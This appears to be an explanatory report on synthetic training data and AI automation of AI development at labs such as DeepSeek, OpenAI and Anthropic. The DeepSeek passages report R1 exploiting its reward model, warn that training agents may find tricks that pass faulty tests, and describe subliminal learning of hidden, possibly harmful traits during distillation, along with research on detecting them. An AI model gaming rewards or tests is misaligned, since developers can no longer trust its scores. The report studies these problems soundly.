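Whether rewriting saves compute overall depends on how large the generator is compared with the model being trained. Maini and colleagues needed about 25,000 GPU-hours to write 85 billion tokens. They estimate that training their 1.3-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens took about 6,000 GPU-hours (the training speed they give implies closer to 11,000, but even then rewriting takes more compute than it saves on one model). Cutting 6,000 hours to a third saves 4,000, so a lab would have to train at least seven such models on the same text to save more compute than the rewriting used.

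Rewriting the training text becomes more worthwhile as the trained model grows. Maini and colleagues estimate that training a 13-billion-parameter model takes about 30,000 GPU-hours. If rewritten text cut that to a third, a single run would still use more compute overall, with 10,000 hours for training and 25,000 for writing the text. A smaller rewriting model that worked three times as fast would bring the total down from 35,000 hours to about 18,000.

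Writing synthetic text can take little compute compared with training a frontier model. A training run with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes about 4.2 million GPU-hours if each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second. Niklaus and colleagues' small generator produced 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 GPU-hours. At that speed, rewriting a third of the run's text would take about 100,000 GPU-hours, or 2 percent of the training compute. REWIRE, an earlier dataset, used a 70-billion-parameter generator and took about 352,000 GPU-hours to produce 400 billion tokens. At that rate, the rewriting would take 70 percent as many GPU-hours as the training, and it would save compute overall only if it cut the amount of training needed by more than a factor of 1.7.

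Writing the text also takes less calendar time than training. A lab can rewrite each page independently of the others, on whatever chips are idle, before the run begins. With 10,000 chips, the small generator would need about ten hours and the training run would need 17 days. If the rewritten text halved the training time, the lab could finish more than a week earlier.

Rewriting therefore saves development time when a small generator serves a large model, or when several models share the text. It mostly shifts compute from training to rewriting when the generator is nearly as large as the model in training, or when the lab uses the text for only one small model. Finding a good recipe also takes compute. Kang and colleagues' experiments alone used more than 100,000 GPU-hours.

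The size of the saving in a frontier run is unknown, because most published comparisons stop at a few hundred billion tokens. Su and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for much longer, on 15 trillion tokens, including 7.2 trillion from their own collection. The model beat Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model trained on the same number of tokens, by 5 points on a broad set of exam questions, but by only half a point on the average of ten benchmarks.

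## How do models make the tasks and solutions used in later training?

Rewriting a web page adds little information to it. Models can contribute more in post-training, because a lab can often check their work before training on it. A model attempts a problem many times, and a verifier (a test, a program or another model) checks each answer. The lab discards the failed attempts and trains the next model on the rest.

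### What the verifier adds

Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving each problem of a certain kind on any one attempt. If it tries each problem 16 times, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19 percent, so the lab gets at least one correct solution to about 81 percent of the problems. Training on those solutions makes the model more likely to succeed next time.

If the lab trained on every attempt instead, nine-tenths of the examples would be wrong, and the model would learn to do roughly what it already does. The model can produce correct answers but can't reliably identify them. The verifier does this using information from outside the model, such as the result of running a program or an answer that a person worked out. Training on filtered solutions can therefore improve a model, while training on unfiltered ones can lead to model collapse. The filter can't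 select a solution that the model never produces, but as the success rate rises over several rounds, the model can start to solve harder problems.

Even a small error rate in the verifier can make a large share of the accepted answers wrong. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer and 2 percent of wrong ones. If 100 of 1,000 attempts are correct, it also accepts 18 of the 900 wrong ones, so about 15 percent of the accepted answers (18 of 118) are wrong. On harder problems, where the model succeeds only 1 percent of the time, the same verifier accepts about 20 wrong answers for every 10 correct ones. A lab therefore needs stricter checks as it moves to harder problems.

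Three papers from 2022 set out the main parts of the method for training models on data that models generate. *STaR* (Zelikman et al.) had a model write out its reasoning on questions with known answers, kept the reasoning that led to the right answer, trained the model on it and repeated the process. *Self-Instruct* (Wang et al.) started from 175 tasks written by people and had GPT-3 write about 52,000 more, with answers. Its software removed near-duplicates but did not check whether the answers were right. Harmfulness is harder to check by program, so *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., at Anthropic) had a model criticize and revise its own answers according to written principles, then used a model's judgements in place of human ratings of harmlessness.

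### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a full pipeline of this kind in unusual detail. DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to its pretrained model, V3-Base. R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question. A program checked its mathematical answers against reference answers and ran its code against tests.

The training software scored each of the 16 attempts by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's own reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and two of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33. Each correct attempt then scores about +2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38, and the software makes the model more likely to write answers like the correct two. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every score is zero and the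 model learns nothing, so labs need problems that the model solves only some of the time. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in all. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek used it to produce training data for a more usable model, R1, in five steps:

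1. R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each of thousands of problems, and software kept the readable ones with correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote others to match, and people checked the results.
2. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on this small set and applied reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
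3. The resulting model attempted a larger set of problems several times each. DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct solutions. For some problems that simple rules could not grade, DeepSeek-V3 compared the answer with a reference answer.
4. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, many of them from V3's own training data, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole collection.
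5. A last round of reinforcement learning mixed checkable problems with general requests, which reward models (models trained to score answers) graded.

After the fourth step, the model scored 78.1 percent on the AIME, about the same as R1-Zero. Filtered solutions were thus enough to give V3-Base a skill that R1-Zero had acquired through millions of attempts. The finished R1 reached 79.8 percent, but it improved more over R1-Zero in following instructions and answering general requests.

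Models also helped to build the verifier. DeepSeek had collected 7,655 programming-contest problems whose official tests were not public, so an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote programs to generate test inputs. DeepSeek relied on solutions people had already written to make sure the tests were reliable. It discarded tests that gave wrong results for correct solutions and kept tests that exposed faulty ones.

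General requests have no such check, and on these R1 learned to exploit the reward model. In one training run, the reward kept rising while the model's performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore used the reward model only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round. For tasks such as writing, it still relied on examples from human annotators.

Creating the 800,000 examples took about 5,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek values at $10,000, or just over one cent per example. Including the cost of training R1-Zero raises this to about 26 cents. Neither figure covers the annotators' pay.

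### Distillation and inherited traits

Distillation means training one model on the output of another, called the teacher. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models from other developers' Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on R1's 800,000 examples. It reports that they surpassed the developers' own instruction-tuned versions. The examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, compared with 14.8 trillion in V3's pretraining, so teaching a model a new skill through distillation takes relatively little compute. But distillation mainly helps weaker models catch up. To surpass the teacher, a lab needs to train the model further or filter the examples to select the teacher's best work.

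Distillation can also happen by accident. DeepSeek did not deliberately use synthetic data in V3's pretraining, but found that some of the web pages in the training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

A student model, trained on another model's output, may inherit traits that no reader could find in that output. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes the procedure, in which researchers instruct a model to love owls and have it write sequences of numbers. They remove any sequence that refers to the trait and fine-tune a copy of the original model on the rest. They also fine-tune a control copy on numbers the model wrote without the instruction. In one of Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the share of the student's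 answers naming the owl as its favourite animal rose from 12 percent to about 60 percent.

The same could happen with a harmful trait. A verifier that checks only whether solutions are correct would not catch it. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that filtering the data by meaning may not be enough either. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) demonstrates the effect on seven new tasks and presents a way to identify an inherited trait without knowing in advance what it is.

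Demonstrations of subliminal learning have usually needed tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), although R1's collection was far larger. The effect also seems to require the teacher and student to come from the same starting model, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that it has not appeared otherwise. The likely reason is that copies of one model have nearly the same parameters, so an adjustment that brings the student's numbers closer to the teacher's also brings its other behaviour closer.

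R1's pipeline meets this condition because DeepSeek trained V3-Base on the output of models that descended from V3-Base. The Qwen and Llama students do not meet it, and a successor pretrained from scratch probably would not either. The risk of passing on hidden traits therefore seems greater between versions of one pretrained model than between separately pretrained generations. Traits visible in the text can pass to any student. It is unknown whether hidden traits survive several rounds of distillation.

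### Generated environments

An agent needs more than a question with a known answer. It trains in an environment, which consists of software it can act on, tools for doing so, a task and a test of the result. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists about 85,000 tasks for agents:

| Type of task | Number | Software | Source of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real | Written by models |
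| Repairing software | 24,667 | Real | Collected online |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real | Collected online |
| Using other tools | 4,417 | Generated | Written by models |

Only about 5 percent of these tasks took place in software that a model had generated. For software repair, DeepSeek collected bug reports from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, along with the fixes that people had written. An agent installed each program and ran its tests. DeepSeek accepted the resulting environment only if the human fix made at least one failing test pass and broke none of the others. This automated much of the work of setting up software, but the problems, solutions and tests still came from programmers.

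In the last row of the table, models produced everything. Given a category such as travel planning, an agent collects data from the internet, stores it in a database and writes tools for querying it. Next, it writes a simple task, a program that solves the task using only those tools, and another program that checks the solution. If the check fails, the agent corrects the programs. It then gradually makes the task harder, adding tools as needed.

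One of the resulting tasks is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated cities, hotels, restaurants or attractions, and with spending limits that depend on the price of the second night's hotel. An itinerary has 15 entries, so ten options for each would give 10¹⁵ possible itineraries, but a program can check any one almost instantly. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. This removes most impossible tasks, but also any valid ones that are still much too hard for the model.

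The generated tasks were difficult enough to be useful. In a sample of 50, an earlier DeepSeek model solved 12 percent at the first attempt and GPT-5 solved 62 percent. Reinforcement learning on only the generated tasks improved results on three outside tests of tool use, while training only on search and code did not, so the skills carried over to tools the model had not seen in training. DeepSeek's total post-training budget exceeded 10 percent of its pretraining cost, and such growth in reinforcement learning is one rival explanation for recent progress.

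Other developers have disclosed similar numbers. The *Kimi K2* report describes more than 3,000 real tools and over 20,000 synthetic ones. *SynthTools* (2025) contains 79,925 tasks in 6,800 environments, all generated by language models. These counts are little guide to quality, which depends partly on how the tools work. In SynthTools and *K2-Horizon*, a language model simulates each tool by writing a plausible reply. K2-Horizon does this because live services limit requests and are unstable at scale. But a model simulating a calendar might omit an appointment that the agent has just added. *Agent World Model* (2026) avoids this by generating 1,000 environments as working programs with databases, which keep a consistent record and make results easier to check. Agents trained only in these environments did well on outside benchmarks.

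Models can also create tasks by damaging something that works. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes inserting bugs into existing programs and writing matching bug reports. Breaking a program is much easier than repairing it, so a model can set problems that it can't yet solve reliably.

Even tests that people have reviewed can be faulty. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of human-validated software tasks, after quality problems emerged. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that a check of 138 tasks found serious problems in 59.4 percent. Generated tests need at least as much scrutiny, because an agent in training may find and repeat any trick that passes them.

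### Models that set their own problems

In self-play, people no longer choose the problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model alternates between proposing small programming puzzles and solving them. It may have to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. Software then runs the code to check the answer.

The proposer gets no reward if the solver always succeeds or always fails. Otherwise, its reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, so a puzzle that the solver gets right a quarter of the time earns 0.75. This favours puzzles that are difficult but possible. The model improved at mathematics as well as programming, although it had trained only on its own coding puzzles.

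The researchers switched off parts of the system to see which ones produced the gain. When they trained only the solver, the average score fell by just 1.4 points, so learning to propose was not the main source. The score fell further when they limited the puzzles to predicting outputs, and also when they hid earlier puzzles from the proposer. The variety of the puzzles seems to have mattered more than the proposer's training. "Zero" in the title refers only to this stage, because the model had already learned from a great deal of human code in pretraining.

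*R-Zero* (2025) removed the outside check as well. One copy of a model wrote mathematical questions for another, and the solver's most common answer was treated as correct. As the questions became harder over three rounds, the share of these answers that were actually correct fell from 79 to 63 percent. A majority vote only reflects the answers a model already tends to give, so self-play without an outside check will probably stall or reinforce mistakes.

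DeepSeek now trains its models to write tasks on a larger scale. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes rewarding a model for writing tasks that are difficult and free of serious flaws. For coding tasks, one agent chooses a starting point in an existing project and decides what to test. Another sets up the software and removes traces of the solution. Several other agents attempt the task, and an inspector reviews their work for errors and ways to cheat. If the inspector finds a problem, a repair agent fixes it and the task goes through the checks again.

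DeepSeek used no new post-training algorithm for this model, and attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" from post-training to synthetic data and environments that were larger, more varied and easier to check. This is the clearest statement by a leading developer that tasks written by models improve later models, but DeepSeek is judging its own work, and the statement does not cover pretraining. DeepSeek also says the model is far from perfect at writing tasks. Many of the tasks start from public code or from work sessions that employees and partner companies shared.

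### What labs still pay people for

Models now do much of the work of writing solutions, setting up software, generating tests and comparing answers. People still supply many of the original problems and decide what counts as a good answer, particularly in fields where no program can check the answers. *Micius-Flash* (2026), for example, describes an automated pipeline for semiconductor engineering that starts from work scenarios reviewed by experts.

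For tasks such as financial analysis, labs often use rubrics, lists of criteria that a model can use to grade an answer. AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write them, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网). It describes a project in which several hundred people wrote sample requests, ideal answers and detailed criteria, spending hours on each. The most specialized work can cost hundreds of dollars an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

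This spending is still growing. Mercor, a company that hires experts to produce training data and evaluate models, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than a year earlier. About 91 percent came from companies that build foundation models, and Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. These figures, from a financial document obtained by The Information and summarized in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂* (茄子, 2026), imply that experts earned about $400 million through Mercor in six months. The six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

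Huxiu reports that Chinese labs pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of how a person used an application, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a work task. R1's filtered solutions cost about a cent each to generate. The price difference suggests that models cannot yet supply records of real work. The two kinds of data are not interchangeable, since a mathematical solution is easy to check, while a record of real work shows what people need done.

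High spending does not prove that all of this data is useful. Huxiu also reports that labs have begun testing how much each purchase improves their models, and have dropped suppliers whose data was disorganized. Some suppliers reportedly sell synthetic data with an expert's endorsement, so some of the spending on human-made data may be going to model output. Mercor is itself moving towards automated training. Riley (2026) reported in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* that Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds environments for agents, in July 2026.

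## How much of the labs' development work do AI systems do now?

AI agents now do a great deal of the programming at OpenAI and Anthropic, and they help run experiments and find out why experiments fail. People still choose most of the research directions. Both companies have published figures, which variously measure how long agents run, how much code they write and how much more productive employees feel. None measures how much of the work goes into architecture search or synthetic data.

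### Agent hours at OpenAI

OpenAI reports that in mid-August 2026 its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. If 100 people each worked eight hours, their agents would have run for a total of 2,480 hours. Before June, agents had run for less time than people worked.

The figure measures how long agents run, though Kahn (2026), in the Fortune article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes it as more than three days of "research output" for each human workday. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach adds as much to the total as one that solves a hard problem in the same time. Four agents that duplicate each other's work for two hours also add a full workday.

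OpenAI also calculates that its median researcher uses more than $600 of inference (the computing needed to run a trained model) a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000. It bases these amounts on the prices its customers pay, so they don't measure what the company itself spends. It counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

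In August, people running experiments at OpenAI ran a record number each, on average, even though the company had paused some reinforcement learning that summer. The increase coincided with wider use of Codex, the company's coding agent, but OpenAI notes that its compute supply has also grown significantly since 2025. More compute could let each person run more experiments even without better agents.

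OpenAI sorted its agents' output tokens into six phases of research defined by Epoch AI: deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Every kind of activity grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs have grown notably since. High-level planning is still a very small share of the tokens. Token counts may understate the agents' part in planning, because stating a decision takes far fewer tokens than writing a program.

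Agents often need help with longer tasks. In over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once. An intervention could be a brief clarification or a correction that kept the task from failing, and the published figure does not separate the two. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

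OpenAI nevertheless believes it has reached its goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. By an intern it means a system that completes clearly specified pieces of research while people direct it, and some of these would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. OpenAI bases this claim on its own measurements, and the post does not describe a test the system had to pass. The next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

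The post does not mention architecture search or synthetic data. Epoch's scheme groups datasets with code in one phase, and research ideas with engineering specifications in another. OpenAI's agents may therefore be designing architectures and writing training data without the figures showing it.

### Lines of code at Anthropic

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share had been in the low single digits before the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have put the figure at 90 percent or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

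In the second quarter of 2026, contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic gives the baseline inconsistently, as 2021–2025 in one place and as 2024 in another. Output per person was constant until 2024 and began to climb in 2025, so if the baseline includes 2025, the increase over 2024 was more than eightfold. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

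Writing 80 percent of the code is also very different from doing 80 percent of the research. Anthropic itself puts the share of work done with only high-level supervision at 26 percent.

Anthropic's other evidence fits the pattern from public tests, in which agents do best when someone else has set the goal. The company asks each new Claude model to speed up a script that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic cautions that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so it is weak evidence about real training runs.

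In a more open-ended project, Claude agents looked for ways to have a weaker model supervise a stronger one. They tried to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

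Anthropic also tested its models' research judgement. It picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another model, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. The figure for Opus 4.5, released about five months earlier, was 51 percent. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judging model preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

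The increase in code has created new delays. Anthropic's staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, and they have more ideas and tools than they can pursue. The company relates this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not become faster limit how much faster the whole can become. If coding takes half of a project's time and becomes instantaneous, the project still takes half as long as before.

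Anthropic's article discusses architecture only in general terms. It names the Transformer and mixtures of experts as examples of rare major ideas, and suggests that progress might stall without a new architecture. It gives no example of Claude designing an architecture and does not discuss synthetic data.

### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times as much code implies about researcher uplift. He started with a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, in which research output equals code to the power β multiplied by all other work to the power 1 − β. The exponent β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI tools, which Kwa set at one half. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8 to the power 0.5, or about 2.83.

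This calculation assumes that researchers still spend half of their time coding. In practice, they might code less, because agents do it quickly, or more, because an hour of coding now achieves so much. Which they choose depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking and interpreting results. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, σ. Kwa repeated the calculation for a range of values, including these:

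| How well code can replace other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 8.0 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| Well (σ = 2) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes because the eightfold increase in code output limits the possible combinations of coding time and speedup per hour. If researchers now spend little time coding, agents must have made each hour of it far more productive, and the time saved goes into other work. If they spend most of their time coding, the speedup per hour must be much smaller. The result is also partly a coincidence, because σ has almost no effect when code output rises by a factor of about 7.4.

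The estimate depends far more on β, which Kwa describes as very uncertain. The first formula would give an uplift of 4.3 if researchers used to spend 70 percent of their time coding, and 1.9 if they used to spend 30 percent. Any share below a third would give an uplift under 2.

Kwa then lowered the estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66 to allow for the possibility that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. The calculation leaves out any help AI gives with tasks other than coding. If AI made those tasks 1.3 times faster, the original estimate of 2.83 would rise to 3.22. His central estimate is about 2.5. Claude checked the mathematics, but no second person did.

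The weakest assumption is that a line of AI-written code is worth as much as a line from before 2025. In METR's trial of early-2025 tools, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, which Kwa calls a "sketchy central estimate", the real increase is 4.4-fold and the uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. He doubts that wordiness explains much more of the increase. AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the baseline, and output then rose to 5.8 and 8 times the baseline in the next two quarters.

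Developers also use agents to build things they would not have bothered to write by hand. One of Kwa's examples from METR is a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another. Some of these tools are useful, but they increase the amount of code much more than the value of the work. People may also spend more time producing code than the research needs because they enjoy working with agents.

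Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. One colleague thought that no single measure could support such a large change of opinion. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it is nearly worthless, he argued, the real increase may be closer to 2.5 times than to eight. The first formula would then give an uplift of only about 1.6. A commenter on the post suspected that most of the new code goes into products such as Claude Code, which may bring in customers without advancing research. Both objections are hard to settle without access to Anthropic's codebase. Kwa's method is still useful because it shows that Anthropic would have to measure how its staff divided their time before and after they had agents, and how much code they need for the same function.

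An uplift of 2.5 would also fit Anthropic's statement in April that AI acceleration was "well short of" doubling its overall progress. With Greenblatt's proposed exponents for labour and compute, even an uplift of 2.83 would speed up research by a factor of only 1.77.

### What employees believe about their own speed

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude tools they built only because AI made them easy to build. Anthropic finds large gains plausible but expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

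Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal fourfold gain would make Anthropic indifferent between keeping its present AI assistance and having no AI assistance but with every technical employee working four times as fast, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI provides a gain that large.

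Earlier staff surveys were even weaker evidence, with fewer than 20 respondents each for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticized the survey's sample size, wording and coarse answer options, and cited its own research on how badly people answer such questions.

METR's best-known example is a trial from early 2025. According to its abstract, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools, mainly the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24 percent, and experts expected 38 to 39 percent,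 according to a summary published by 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics education site.

The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, yet even after finishing them, the developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster. The slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, because the tools have improved enormously. The misjudgement matters more for Anthropic's poll, because these experienced developers got even the direction of the effect wrong when estimating it for their own work just after doing it.

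METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took the original developers 18 percent less time with AI and the new ones 4 percent less, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR considers them unreliable and probably too low, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI tended to be left out. Some developers refused to join because they would have to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent held back tasks that they did not want to do without it. One completed none of the tasks on which METR had disallowed AI.

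The second trial also paid $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first, which may have made people less willing to give up their tools. The work was also harder to time, because developers often did something else while an agent was running. Despite these problems, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) interprets the results as a sign that newer models speed up developers materially.

In its latest productivity survey, run between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers separately how AI affected the speed and the value of their work. For example, a researcher might spend an hour using AI to build an interactive chart that would have taken two working days by hand. The work went 16 times faster, but without AI the researcher would have skipped the chart and lost very little. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, while the median reported increase in value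 was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

Epoch AI faced the same problem when it had language models estimate how long the output of Codex engineers would have taken without AI. It regards the result as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

Even METR's lower figures for value may be too high. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR examined seven respondents who claimed gains in value of tenfold or more. In the two cases where it could see the finished work, it was confident that the respondents had exaggerated. About 2 percent of the people contacted by email responded, so they may not be typical.

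METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers, who may judge value more soberly than the people doing the work. Another solution is to give everyone the same task, as METR did when it compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, so that participants cannot choose work that suits AI.

Anthropic's official assessment is more cautious than its staff's answers. In its August risk report, the company said AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). It had become less sure of this because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. In November, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported an outside estimate that development was about twice as fast as a year earlier, although Anthropic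 had redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on.

### AlphaEvolve at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has reported a contribution by AI that depends much less on people's impressions. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent announced in May 2025, improves programs by evolution. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts the system may change and writes a second program that scores the results. AlphaEvolve picks promising earlier versions from a database and gives them to Gemini models, which propose edits. It then runs and scores the edited programs and adds the good ones to the database for later rounds.

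Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of the computation in a neural network. A chip cannot hold a large matrix in its fastest memory, so software cuts the matrix into tiles and works through them one at a time. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrix and on the chip. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing the tile size and timed each candidate on Google's AI chips.

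The new rule made the affected programs 23 percent faster on average, but it shortened Gemini's training by only 1 percent because those programs accounted for about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve also reduced the engineering work from months to days, which may matter more because engineers can repeat the process for other programs. Separately, AlphaEvolve found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources.

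These gains are modest, but Gemini helped to speed up its own training. In this case, AlphaEvolve made the network's computation faster without changing the architecture or what the network computed. An engineer could use the same method to search for architectures by scoring how well a small trained model performs instead of how fast code runs, but that search would have all the problems of small-scale trials.

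AlphaEvolve's result is a better measure of what AI contributed than a count of agent hours or lines of code, because engineers can time a program before and after a change. But it covers one successful project and doesn't show how much of Google DeepMind's work AI does overall. METR also warns that reports of AI's contributions to AI R&D tend to over-represent successes.

### Models in Chinese labs' own development

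Moonshot and DeepSeek have described specific jobs they gave their models. Moonshot used an early version of Kimi K3 to optimize its chip programs. Like the AlphaEvolve project, this made the model faster without changing its design.

DeepSeek is much more explicit about data. Its account of the agent-written tasks used to train V4.1-Flash is direct evidence that a leading developer uses synthetic data to improve its models. The account also covers the resulting model's quality, which OpenAI's agent-workdays and Anthropic's lines of code do not measure. But it does not show how many hours of human work the agents replaced, or whether the model was ready sooner.

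## Are frontier models being released more often?

OpenAI and Anthropic now release a flagship model about every seven to eleven weeks, compared with every four to eight months in 2023. The time between Google's flagship releases has followed no steady trend.

Counts for the whole industry suggest a larger speed-up. Segreto, in *The Release Clock*, counted flagship releases from seven labs and found that the average gap between them fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. Segreto attributes much of this drop to new labs entering the field. If one company releases a model every 60 days and seven others start doing the same, the average gap falls to 7.5 days even though no company has sped up. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* has a similar problem. It also includes 63 OpenAI releases among its 223, far more than the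 number of times OpenAI has replaced its best model.

### Intervals between flagships

A better measure is the time between one company's successive flagships. The table below lists general-purpose models that a company offered to the public as its best so far, for either general use or difficult reasoning. It leaves out smaller versions, models only for coding, previews for selected partners and updates that kept the same name. The date is the first day of public access, or the start of a rollout that reached ordinary users within days. From Gemini Pro onwards, Google's dates come from its list of releases for programmers, which can lag behind its announcements.

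| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 (14 Mar), GPT-4 Turbo (6 Nov) | Claude (14 Mar), Claude 2 (11 Jul), Claude 2.1 (21 Nov) | PaLM 2 (10 May), Gemini Pro (13 Dec) |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (13 May), o1 (12 Sep, as a preview) | Claude 3 Opus (4 Mar), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 Jun) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (9 Apr) |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 (27 Feb), o3 (16 Apr), GPT-5 (7 Aug), GPT-5.1 (12 Nov), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb), Opus 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep), Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | Gemini 2.0 Pro (5 Feb), 2.5 Pro (25 Mar), 3 Pro (18 Nov) |
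| 2026 | GPT-5.4 (5 Mar), GPT-5.5 (23 Apr), GPT-5.6 (mid-year), GPT-6 Astra (3 Sep), GPT-6.2 Astra (17 Nov) | Opus 4.6 (5 Feb), Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (by June), Fable 5 (by 12 June), Fable 5.1 (by 3 Sep), Fable 5.2 (9 Nov) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 Feb), Gemini 4 Argon (13 Oct), Gemini 4 Carbon (10 Nov) |

The next table gives the median interval in days, with the number of intervals in parentheses. Each interval is assigned to the year in which it ended. Four of the 2026 dates are approximate, so two of the medians are given as ranges that cover every possible date.

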